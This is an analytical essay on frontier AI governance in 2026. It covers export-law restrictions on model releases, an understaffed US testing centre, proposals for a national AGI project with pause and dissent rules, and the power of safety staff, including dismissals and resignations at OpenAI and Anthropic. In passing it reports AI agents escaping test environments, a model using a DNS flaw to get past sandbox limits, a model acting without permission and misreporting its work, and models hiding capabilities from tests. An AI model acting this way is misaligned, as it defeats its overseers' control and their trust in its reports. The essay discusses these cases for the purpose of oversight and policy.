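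A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. President Trump pulled the draft amid concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* adds that he reportedly did so after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares it with the rejected draft.

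The signed order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. It also left the term "covered frontier model" undefined. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to devise a classified test for determining which models qualified.

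They had not finished when the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction formally covered foreign access, but it also affected Americans. Representative Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had awkwardly used an export law to delay the models' public release, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). The administration then asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which at first went to a small set of American companies.

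Later in June, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary order had become a licensing system in practice. Ball works at OpenAI, whose model was one of those affected, though he wrote that the essay was not the company's view. He had earlier worked in the Trump White House and contributed to its AI strategy. He complained mainly that no company could know what it had to do to get a licence. He thought the administration didn't know either, and would therefore refuse every request for a general release until it had a standard.

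Ball also described the drawbacks of delaying releases and restricting access. Developers earn back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Data centres that companies built for a world market cannot cover their costs by serving perhaps 100 approved customers. Safeguards improve through heavy public use, and defenders can't benefit from a model they aren't allowed to have. Most of all, he feared that a few already powerful groups, including the government, would have the best AI to themselves.

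His forecast of constant refusal was too pessimistic. The administration lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 around the start of July, before it had finished a standard. His complaint about secrecy has held up better. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the White House showed developers a draft standard in late July. The public had still not seen the final version in September.

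Even so, Ball does not oppose government limits. He calls the administration's security concerns serious and wants clear, predictable rules. The episode supports his case for such rules. It also weakens the argument that government limits bind all rivals equally, because the June restrictions applied only to particular models from two companies. A developer under such an order loses ground to its competitors, just as it would if it slowed down alone.

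### Whether the government has the staff to do it

Officials who set limits need people who can tell when a model exceeds them. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, does that job. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. Congress never authorised it, so its founders paid for it with what Reich called "couch change" from the department's budget.

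CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That is less than 1% of what each developer covered by Anthropic's draft bill would spend, since the bill applies to those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. Ball wrote in June that other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the Mythos crisis and could not communicate with other agencies.

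The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders can't check whether that has happened if the centre publishes nothing.

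Britain shows that a government can hire the necessary people. Its AI Security Institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. It employs more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. The institute had early access to Mythos, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release, so its record is evidence about testing but not enforcement.

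More money might fix part of the American problem. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the June draft bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre for three years. That is ten times the centre's present budget and more than the British institute gets, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

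Until the centre has enough staff to test models on time, developers could release them untested even where testing is mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the centre must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would similarly let a developer deploy a model if the National Security Agency did not finish its review within 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

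Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so their 30-day reviews would have overlapped. Congress could reverse the default and forbid release until the review is finished. An understaffed agency would then delay every model, and developers would be back in the position Ball described.

### President Trump's objections and the race with China

Trump doesn't accept that there is a problem for new rules to solve. On 14 September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Supporters of regulation answer that a company may want a rule that would ruin it if it alone complied, provided that its rivals have to comply too.

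The president's record is less consistent than his language. His administration restricted two models in June, and the accord he signed with six companies in September says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. But the White House has fought limits proposed by others, including a Utah Republican's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill passed a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

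Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that some sceptical Republicans might help them pass new rules.

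The more serious objection is that American law cannot slow China. Trump said at the signing of the accord that there would be a winner and a loser, and "probably" no second place. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If his 60-to-90-day wait delayed the next generation of models by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss might be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. But the wait would apply to each powerful new model, so the delays could add up.

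Amodei responds by proposing to lengthen the lead. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and protect model weights and algorithmic secrets. He also wants stronger measures against distillation, which is training one model on another's output. If these measures worked, American developers could be more cautious. But the measures would not remove the pressure, and a president who opposed the safety rules might enforce only the export controls.

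The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, earlier described a plan in which countries coordinate before any of them regulates heavily at home. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group concedes that starting with domestic rules may be better. Whether that is safe depends on how large the American lead is.

### Whether the largest companies would write the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would protect established companies by keeping new ones out of the market. He argues that rules designed for firms that can afford large legal teams would let those firms write the rules. Trump makes nearly the opposite complaint, that strict regulation would bankrupt the leading companies.

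The usual reply is that thresholds spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties in the June draft applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small start-up would be exempt from nearly all of these rules, but it would have to follow them if it grew enough to challenge the leaders. Large developers could then spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than the newcomer could.

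Le Pogam has a better case about who drafts the limits, which thresholds don't settle. Anthropic wrote a bill that would set a high bar for government action against its own models and allow no federal agency except the Commerce Department to suspend them. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules it can accept. Congress can reduce this danger by taking evidence from people with no stake in the companies, but it would need technical advisers who don't hope to work for a developer later.

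Many large technology firms want less regulation, or at least a single set of rules. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Even if the estimate were right, it would support uniform rules rather than weak ones.

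Le Pogam's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would control the off switch. In June, officials applied criteria that nobody outside could read, which gives this criticism some force. Anthropic's draft would send the decision to a judge, who could demand evidence and could not be dismissed by the president, but a court may act too slowly to stop a training run. Publishing the limits would let developers challenge unfair orders and let the public see when the government had excused a company that broke the limits. In cybersecurity, though, a full description of the test might help attackers or lead developers to train their models to pass it, so some of the criteria would probably have to stay secret.

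## The case for a government-run project

When a government only sets limits, companies keep the models, the staff and most of the expertise. Supporters of a government-run project want the state to control goals, resources and execution. It would bring the most advanced development into one programme, decide how much risk to accept, pay for the work and direct the research. The aim is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, or the superintelligence that might follow.

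Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the developers would likely merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and work for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does. He didn't expect the army to employ the researchers.

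That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The wartime Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. All 12 commissioners, who advise Congress on China, voted for the report. They proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of other customers'. Both measures concern resources, and the recommendation leaves open who would decide how much risk to run.

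### Theft, racing and public accountability

The security argument is that foreign spies can easily reach private laboratories. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Insiders said that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models, and one researcher repeated a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". American agencies don't spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may know more about a new model than the US government does. Most of this testimony is anonymous. If it is right, though, a developer can't rely on its lead to give it time to slow down for safety, because a rival can copy its work and carry on.

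But a government can improve security without running the research. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks China may well be stealing model weights now, and wants Congress to make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models. A national project also would not be secure from the start. Harris and Harris warn that its data centres would depend on Chinese components, which could take years to replace.

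A single project would also end the race between American developers. Aschenbrenner thinks safety may require giving up part of the American lead, and a single project could decide to do that without needing domestic rivals to agree. It could also apply the same rules for pausing to all the work.

One argument for a government-run project is public accountability, since nobody elected the people now in charge. Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive who controls superintelligence to one who commands nuclear weapons. He argues that courts, elections and military law have restrained the American government for centuries, while special governance structures at AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) likewise calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government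 Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that even Sam Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely.

The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and that, according to polls, most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Moving AI under the same chain of command could shift power from a few executives to one president. Aschenbrenner wrote that the country would need the government "regardless of the Administration". But a project launched now could let President Trump, who dismisses the danger, decide how much risk to accept, unless Congress gave that decision to someone else.

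Some proposals would give the state a share of control while companies kept running the work. According to *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*, Senator Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in stock, which would give the government voting shares and equal board representation. The publisher Steve Forbes objects that the government would then be both regulator and participant. In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) also prefers that the government remain a referee. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies and expects state influence to grow through equity stakes, subsidies and security vetoes.

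### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

If the government took over development, it would still have to divide the decisions among its own people. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out how, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The report covers how to reduce the dangers of centralising if it happens, and takes no position on whether it is likely or wise.

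Hastings-Woodhouse gives the project three priorities. It should keep measuring how hard it is to align AI more capable than people, stay able to abandon the race if the evidence turns bad, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. Seven safety features support them:

1. Reporting rules bring warnings from technical teams to the people in charge, with an emergency line and a protected channel for dissent.
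2. Pause rules determine who can stop a training run and what it takes to restart one.
3. A civilian board of technical experts approves or forbids the most dangerous steps.
4. Internal auditors examine the project's methods, while a separate team estimates the risk.
5. An intelligence and planning office tracks rival countries and prepares for crises, including stolen weights and an attempted coup by project insiders.
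6. A verification team develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems get and how far they may speed up the work. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

Technical teams would report at fixed intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever effective compute (processing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set multiple. They would also report as soon as a model showed any capability on a prepared list. Reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk monitors, which would make it harder for one manager to hide bad news. A capability would trigger a report well before it was dangerous enough to trigger a pause, so the board would have time to prepare.

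The auditors and the risk monitors would divide their work much as in the three lines model. The auditors would also look for flaws in the project's safety methods, for instance by trying to show how an alignment method could fail. Before each new stage, the risk monitors would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody has a reliable method for doing this. The monitors would have no say in whether the project proceeds. NASA also separates technical authority over safety from programme management.

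A researcher who thinks the project is taking too much risk could use the dissent channel. It is meant to settle disputes, whereas some government dissent channels only record them. It is based on a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which three people, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the complainant's chain of command, review the case. A representative could argue the case to keep the researcher anonymous, and the researcher could appeal. Anonymity matters because agencies have sometimes retaliated against dissenters despite forbidding it. Existing law may not protect people who use such channels, and it requires some whistleblowers to show a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about an AI model nobody fully understands. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a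 catastrophe less likely.

The AGI board's power would come from an act of Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for its membership. That board has up to five expert members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no party may hold more than three seats. It can only make recommendations, but the AGI board could forbid the project from training a larger model or using a new one for research. The AGI board would set the acceptable level of technical risk but would not decide how the country uses AI against its rivals. Technical teams would choose and carry out the safety research, with a separate team for each approach because nobody knows which will work.

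### A dangerous capability appears during training

Suppose a junior engineer tests an unfinished model and finds that it can guide an amateur through making and releasing a biological weapon. The capability is on the list, so the technical team must report it. An emergency message could reach the president, the board, the auditors and the risk monitors at the same time. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying a system that American agencies have used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, that system cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

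The engineer can also stop the run without a manager's approval by telling a designated senior colleague to halt it. Senior staff take turns in this role, and whoever is on duty has no contact with the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to manipulate them. Within about an hour, the staff who called the halt explain it to the auditors and risk monitors. If the threat looks credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The president can also order a halt, but must go through the same colleague because the data centre has no outside connection.

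Only the board can approve a restart if lower levels haven't resolved the concern. The technical team must first argue in a safety case that resuming would not pose an intolerable risk, and the board must accept it by a supermajority. If the board had five members and a two-thirds rule, two of them could keep the run stopped. The president can halt training but cannot resume it, although a president who could dismiss board members might be able to get around the board's refusal.

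Hastings-Woodhouse would let the engineer stop first and explain afterwards, as workers on Toyota's production lines can. OpenAI instead gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before a pause. A saboteur could abuse the power to stop first. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a weaker version in which staff ask the auditors or risk monitors for a pause, but a fast-moving model might escape before they answered.

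The bigger difficulty comes at the restart. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The commission, by contrast, wanted a project "dedicated to racing". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines such a race as one in which a country avoids rules that would slow its own development. A Congress that paid for a race might therefore refuse to create this board, or the president might fill it with people who rarely say no.

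### Whether one project would concentrate too much power

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought describes this conclusion as very uncertain.

Competing developers limit one another's power. They have the expertise to spot a rival's misconduct and a reason to expose it, and they have to sell their best models to stay competitive. A single project could keep its best system to itself. With fewer outside experts watching, a small group could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them and use it to seize power. The project would also work closely with the government, which might otherwise check its power.

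Supporters can answer that a project could sell access to its models, let many companies adapt them, and publish its risk analyses. Forethought accepts that this would help, but asks what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring the rules. A government monopoly could stop selling access without losing customers to rivals, as a private developer would. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes limiting the board's powers and preparing for an attempted coup, but leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to study.

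Independent criticism might also disappear. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes recruiting board members from outside bodies such as METR, which evaluates AI models, because the project may already have absorbed many or most of the companies' employees. Everyone in the project would be subject to secrecy rules, and an opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent among atomic scientists. A good channel for dissent would let an engineer challenge a decision, but it could not replace criticism from a rival laboratory that had run its own experiments.

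Forethought is also less worried than Aschenbrenner about the race between American companies. Regulation could slow it, and competition sometimes improves safety, as when companies publish research to look more responsible than their rivals. Teams inside a single project might still race one another. A government could gain some benefits of centralisation by requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

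### How China might respond

Whether centralising would make the race with China safer depends on which country gains more speed. Merging American computing power could lengthen the US lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in reply, try harder to steal the weights or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A large bureaucracy might also work more slowly than several companies. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead. (The government could also help companies gain lead time without merging them, an idea behind the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's Plan B.)

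A single project would have fewer security systems to defend against theft and more money to do it, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks the project's model weights would be harder to steal, but is unsure whether China would be less likely to get them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) rates a national project as high-risk for war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control over AI, but low-risk for misuse. It rates light regulation of private companies as high-risk for loss of control and misuse, and medium-risk for war and authoritarian rule. On these ratings, centralising AI development would reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risks of war and authoritarian rule, and the risk of losing control would remain high. The ratings are judgements by researchers who favour an international halt over either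 course.

Forethought says several findings could change its mind, such as evidence that only a single project would be secure enough or that China lacks the chips to respond. Its view also depends on how it ranks the dangers. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who puts it at 50% might accept more concentrated power to reduce that chance even modestly. Forethought is more confident that a well-run version of either arrangement would be better than a badly run version of the other.

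A project run by several democracies might reduce the danger of one government misusing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies for this reason, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores what an international version could look like. But the governments would have to agree on the risk limit, which could slow urgent decisions.

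### The Manhattan Project comparison

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves, while the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. Scientists had wide control over the technical work but little over its purpose. In 1945 the government set up a civilian Interim Committee to advise the president on nuclear matters, including the use of the bomb. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other project scientists disagreed with these physicists about bombing Japan and said so in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition, but they did not change the outcome. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts to have votes on the AGI board.

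The wartime project also shows how fear of a rival can lead people to accept more risk. Several of its scientists later concluded that they had overestimated German and Soviet progress. Before the first test explosion, the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore separate the people who assess China's progress from those building AGI, who could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster.

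The comparison also fails in other ways. The government built the bomb in its own programme and kept it, whereas private companies already own the leading AI models and sell access to the public. Gibbons notes that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release, which lets many people put a model to harmful use. An AI project would have to control the everyday use of its systems as well as who could order an attack. Testing is different too, because a model, unlike a bomb, may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Verification would also be harder. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but in a data centre they would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. Two national projects that wanted to stop racing would therefore struggle to prove to each other that they had stopped.

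## The case for giving technical staff authority of their own

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a national project, a junior engineer can halt a training run and explain the decision afterwards. Private developers could give their technical staff similar powers without a government takeover.

One argument for giving technical staff authority of their own is that they run the tests and read the logs, so they often learn of a fault before the directors do. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had complained to executives about weak security and testing. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* reported that some had worried about security and monitoring before the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments. If so, some employees saw the weakness in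 time but couldn't insist on a repair. Such reports make employees' judgment look a little better than it is, since reporters rarely hear about warnings of problems that never happened.

Staff are also hard to replace. Brookings describes pay packages of $5 million or more a year for standout researchers, and notes that a company can't quickly find more people with the right doctorate. This scarcity has let staff oppose military contracts, ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their employer and push executives into creating oversight bodies, all of which are rare elsewhere in Silicon Valley.

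The article also argues that staff often care about different things than leaders do. They hear more criticism, come from a wider range of backgrounds and have less pride at stake in changing their minds. It suggests that staff press for an elected representative on the board or for a works council, a body through which employees in some countries advise management. In response to fears that this would slow a company down, the article points to other industries, where firms that shared power well became more competitive.

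### Four kinds of staff power

Staff can influence safety in four ways, and each depends on different conditions.

1. **Choosing the research.** Staff decide which dangers to study and which safeguards to build. They need compute, time, access to the models, and colleagues who will use what they make.
2. **Refusing or halting work.** Staff need a rule that lets one person stop a run without permission, or enough people refusing together that the company can't just reassign the job.
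3. **Dissent and disclosure.** Staff object internally or take their concerns outside. They need clear rules on what they may share, and someone other than their own managers to settle disputes.
4. **Resignation.** Staff who leave need savings, the freedom to speak afterwards, and either rare skills or a public that will listen.

### Ten concerned employees in a careless company

Staff can have some control over research even where leadership gives them almost no formal authority. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research imagines a rushed developer that talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. Shlegeris says a careful developer would want less than a 1% chance of its AI systems escaping in their first year of use, but this company has no such standard.

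Like many start-ups, the company mostly lets people do whatever they think needs doing. But the ten have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only while leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them. Their safeguards therefore have to use few resources and require almost nothing from anyone else. If a safeguard makes another team's work harder, the company will remove it. Anything complicated has to stay within their own team.

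Even so, Shlegeris thinks ten people could reduce the danger substantially. They could gather evidence to persuade management, install safeguards against models escaping, and work towards a model that people could reasonably trust with further decisions. He expects many more people who share their concerns to work outside the company than inside it, so outsiders could develop methods that the ten could install with few resources. If the careless company is ahead, its more responsible rivals might do more good by producing research it can adopt than by reducing the risks from their own models.

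Shlegeris sometimes pictures the ten with 3% of the company's compute, a figure that commenters on the post disputed. One commenter, who had persuaded him to use a higher number, reasoned that ten people would be 1% of a company's roughly 1,000 researchers. The commenter thought they could get more than 1% of the compute because some of their requests would make sense for other reasons, such as monitoring how employees use models. Another commenter, Rohin, also started at 1% but guessed 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for an unusually able group, because safety staff wouldn't be one of the compute-hungry capability teams and the company would value their work less than other researchers' work.

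At a company with 100,000 AI chips, those guesses would mean 3,000, 1,000 or 300 chips for the ten. Nobody in the exchange had data to show which guess was right. The answer may not be decisive, because Rohin thought the ten could do useful safety work with even the lowest share, 0.3%.

Rohin mainly objected that almost every useful safeguard disrupts someone else's work. Large companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers move on as soon as something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. A defender of the scenario replied that Rohin was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would deal mainly with models used inside the company. Rohin made a partial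 exception for reviewing records of internal use after the fact, especially if the company could also learn something it wanted to know from the same analysis.

The exception suggests that the ten would do best with safeguards that also help the business. They would also need people skills. Rohin thought ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little, and a defender of the scenario agreed that some of the group would need unusual drive and political sense. The company could still shut them out by restricting what teams tell one another, or it could decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them.

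### Stopping a training run or a release

OpenAI already expects staff to pause training in some circumstances. On 20 September, a research model that should have had no internet access used a flaw in DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, to reach a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert had the highest priority, OpenAI took about five times as long as the 30 minutes it allows.

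Stopping a release requires leadership's agreement. In September, OpenAI's safety team found that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI scrapped the October release. The team's evidence clearly influenced the decision, but OpenAI also had another model to sell. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol that week at one-fifth of Astra's price. Leadership might give the same evidence less weight if it concerned the company's only new product.

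If one employee refuses a task, a manager can usually give it to someone else. Refusal is more powerful when only a few people can do the work and most of them refuse together.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and all three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Three weeks before the dismissals, Korbak wrote about being "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

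OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. It suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing The Wall Street Journal. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They deny breaking any rules. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. In an open letter, the three said they had discussed their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

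OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but they did not say what it was. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter that OpenAI should ensure its models can still be monitored and should place outside assessors in the company.

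Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent channel would have sent a safety dispute to a separate panel. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who haven't seen the evidence may decide that talking to outside researchers is too dangerous. The letter said this was already happening. OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Written rules on what staff may share, and with whom, would make such cases easier to judge.

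### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes a post in which he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but that they raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers to call for different conditions and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

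Coxon's accusation was narrower than some headlines implied. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what some insiders expect than of anything Anthropic had done.

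It also cost him money, because he had worked at Anthropic for four months and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Nvidia's Huang admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

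Within days, the leaders of rival developers agreed that progress should slow. On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began work on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reported. The Chinese government dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

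It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The Hugging Face hack had already alarmed many people, and safety groups quickly spread his post, which got more than 125 million views. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August without a comparable reaction. An employee who resigns can't count on getting as much attention as Coxon did.

David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He thought advanced AI needed safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation.

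Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted them to hold off building much more capable systems until new science could ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's answer that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its real-time monitoring and pausing training when necessary. These measures could catch bad behaviour earlier, but they don't supply the science he asked for. Robinson had helped to write the company's rules and still could not get it to take the care he thought it needed, which shows how little authority can come with an important safety job.

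### Whether safety-minded staff should stay

On 8 October, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), a letter asking researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He also warns insiders about motivated reasoning. For years he told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. The letter is partly a recruiting appeal for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, which has more than $200 million in commitments from the Canadian and German governments.

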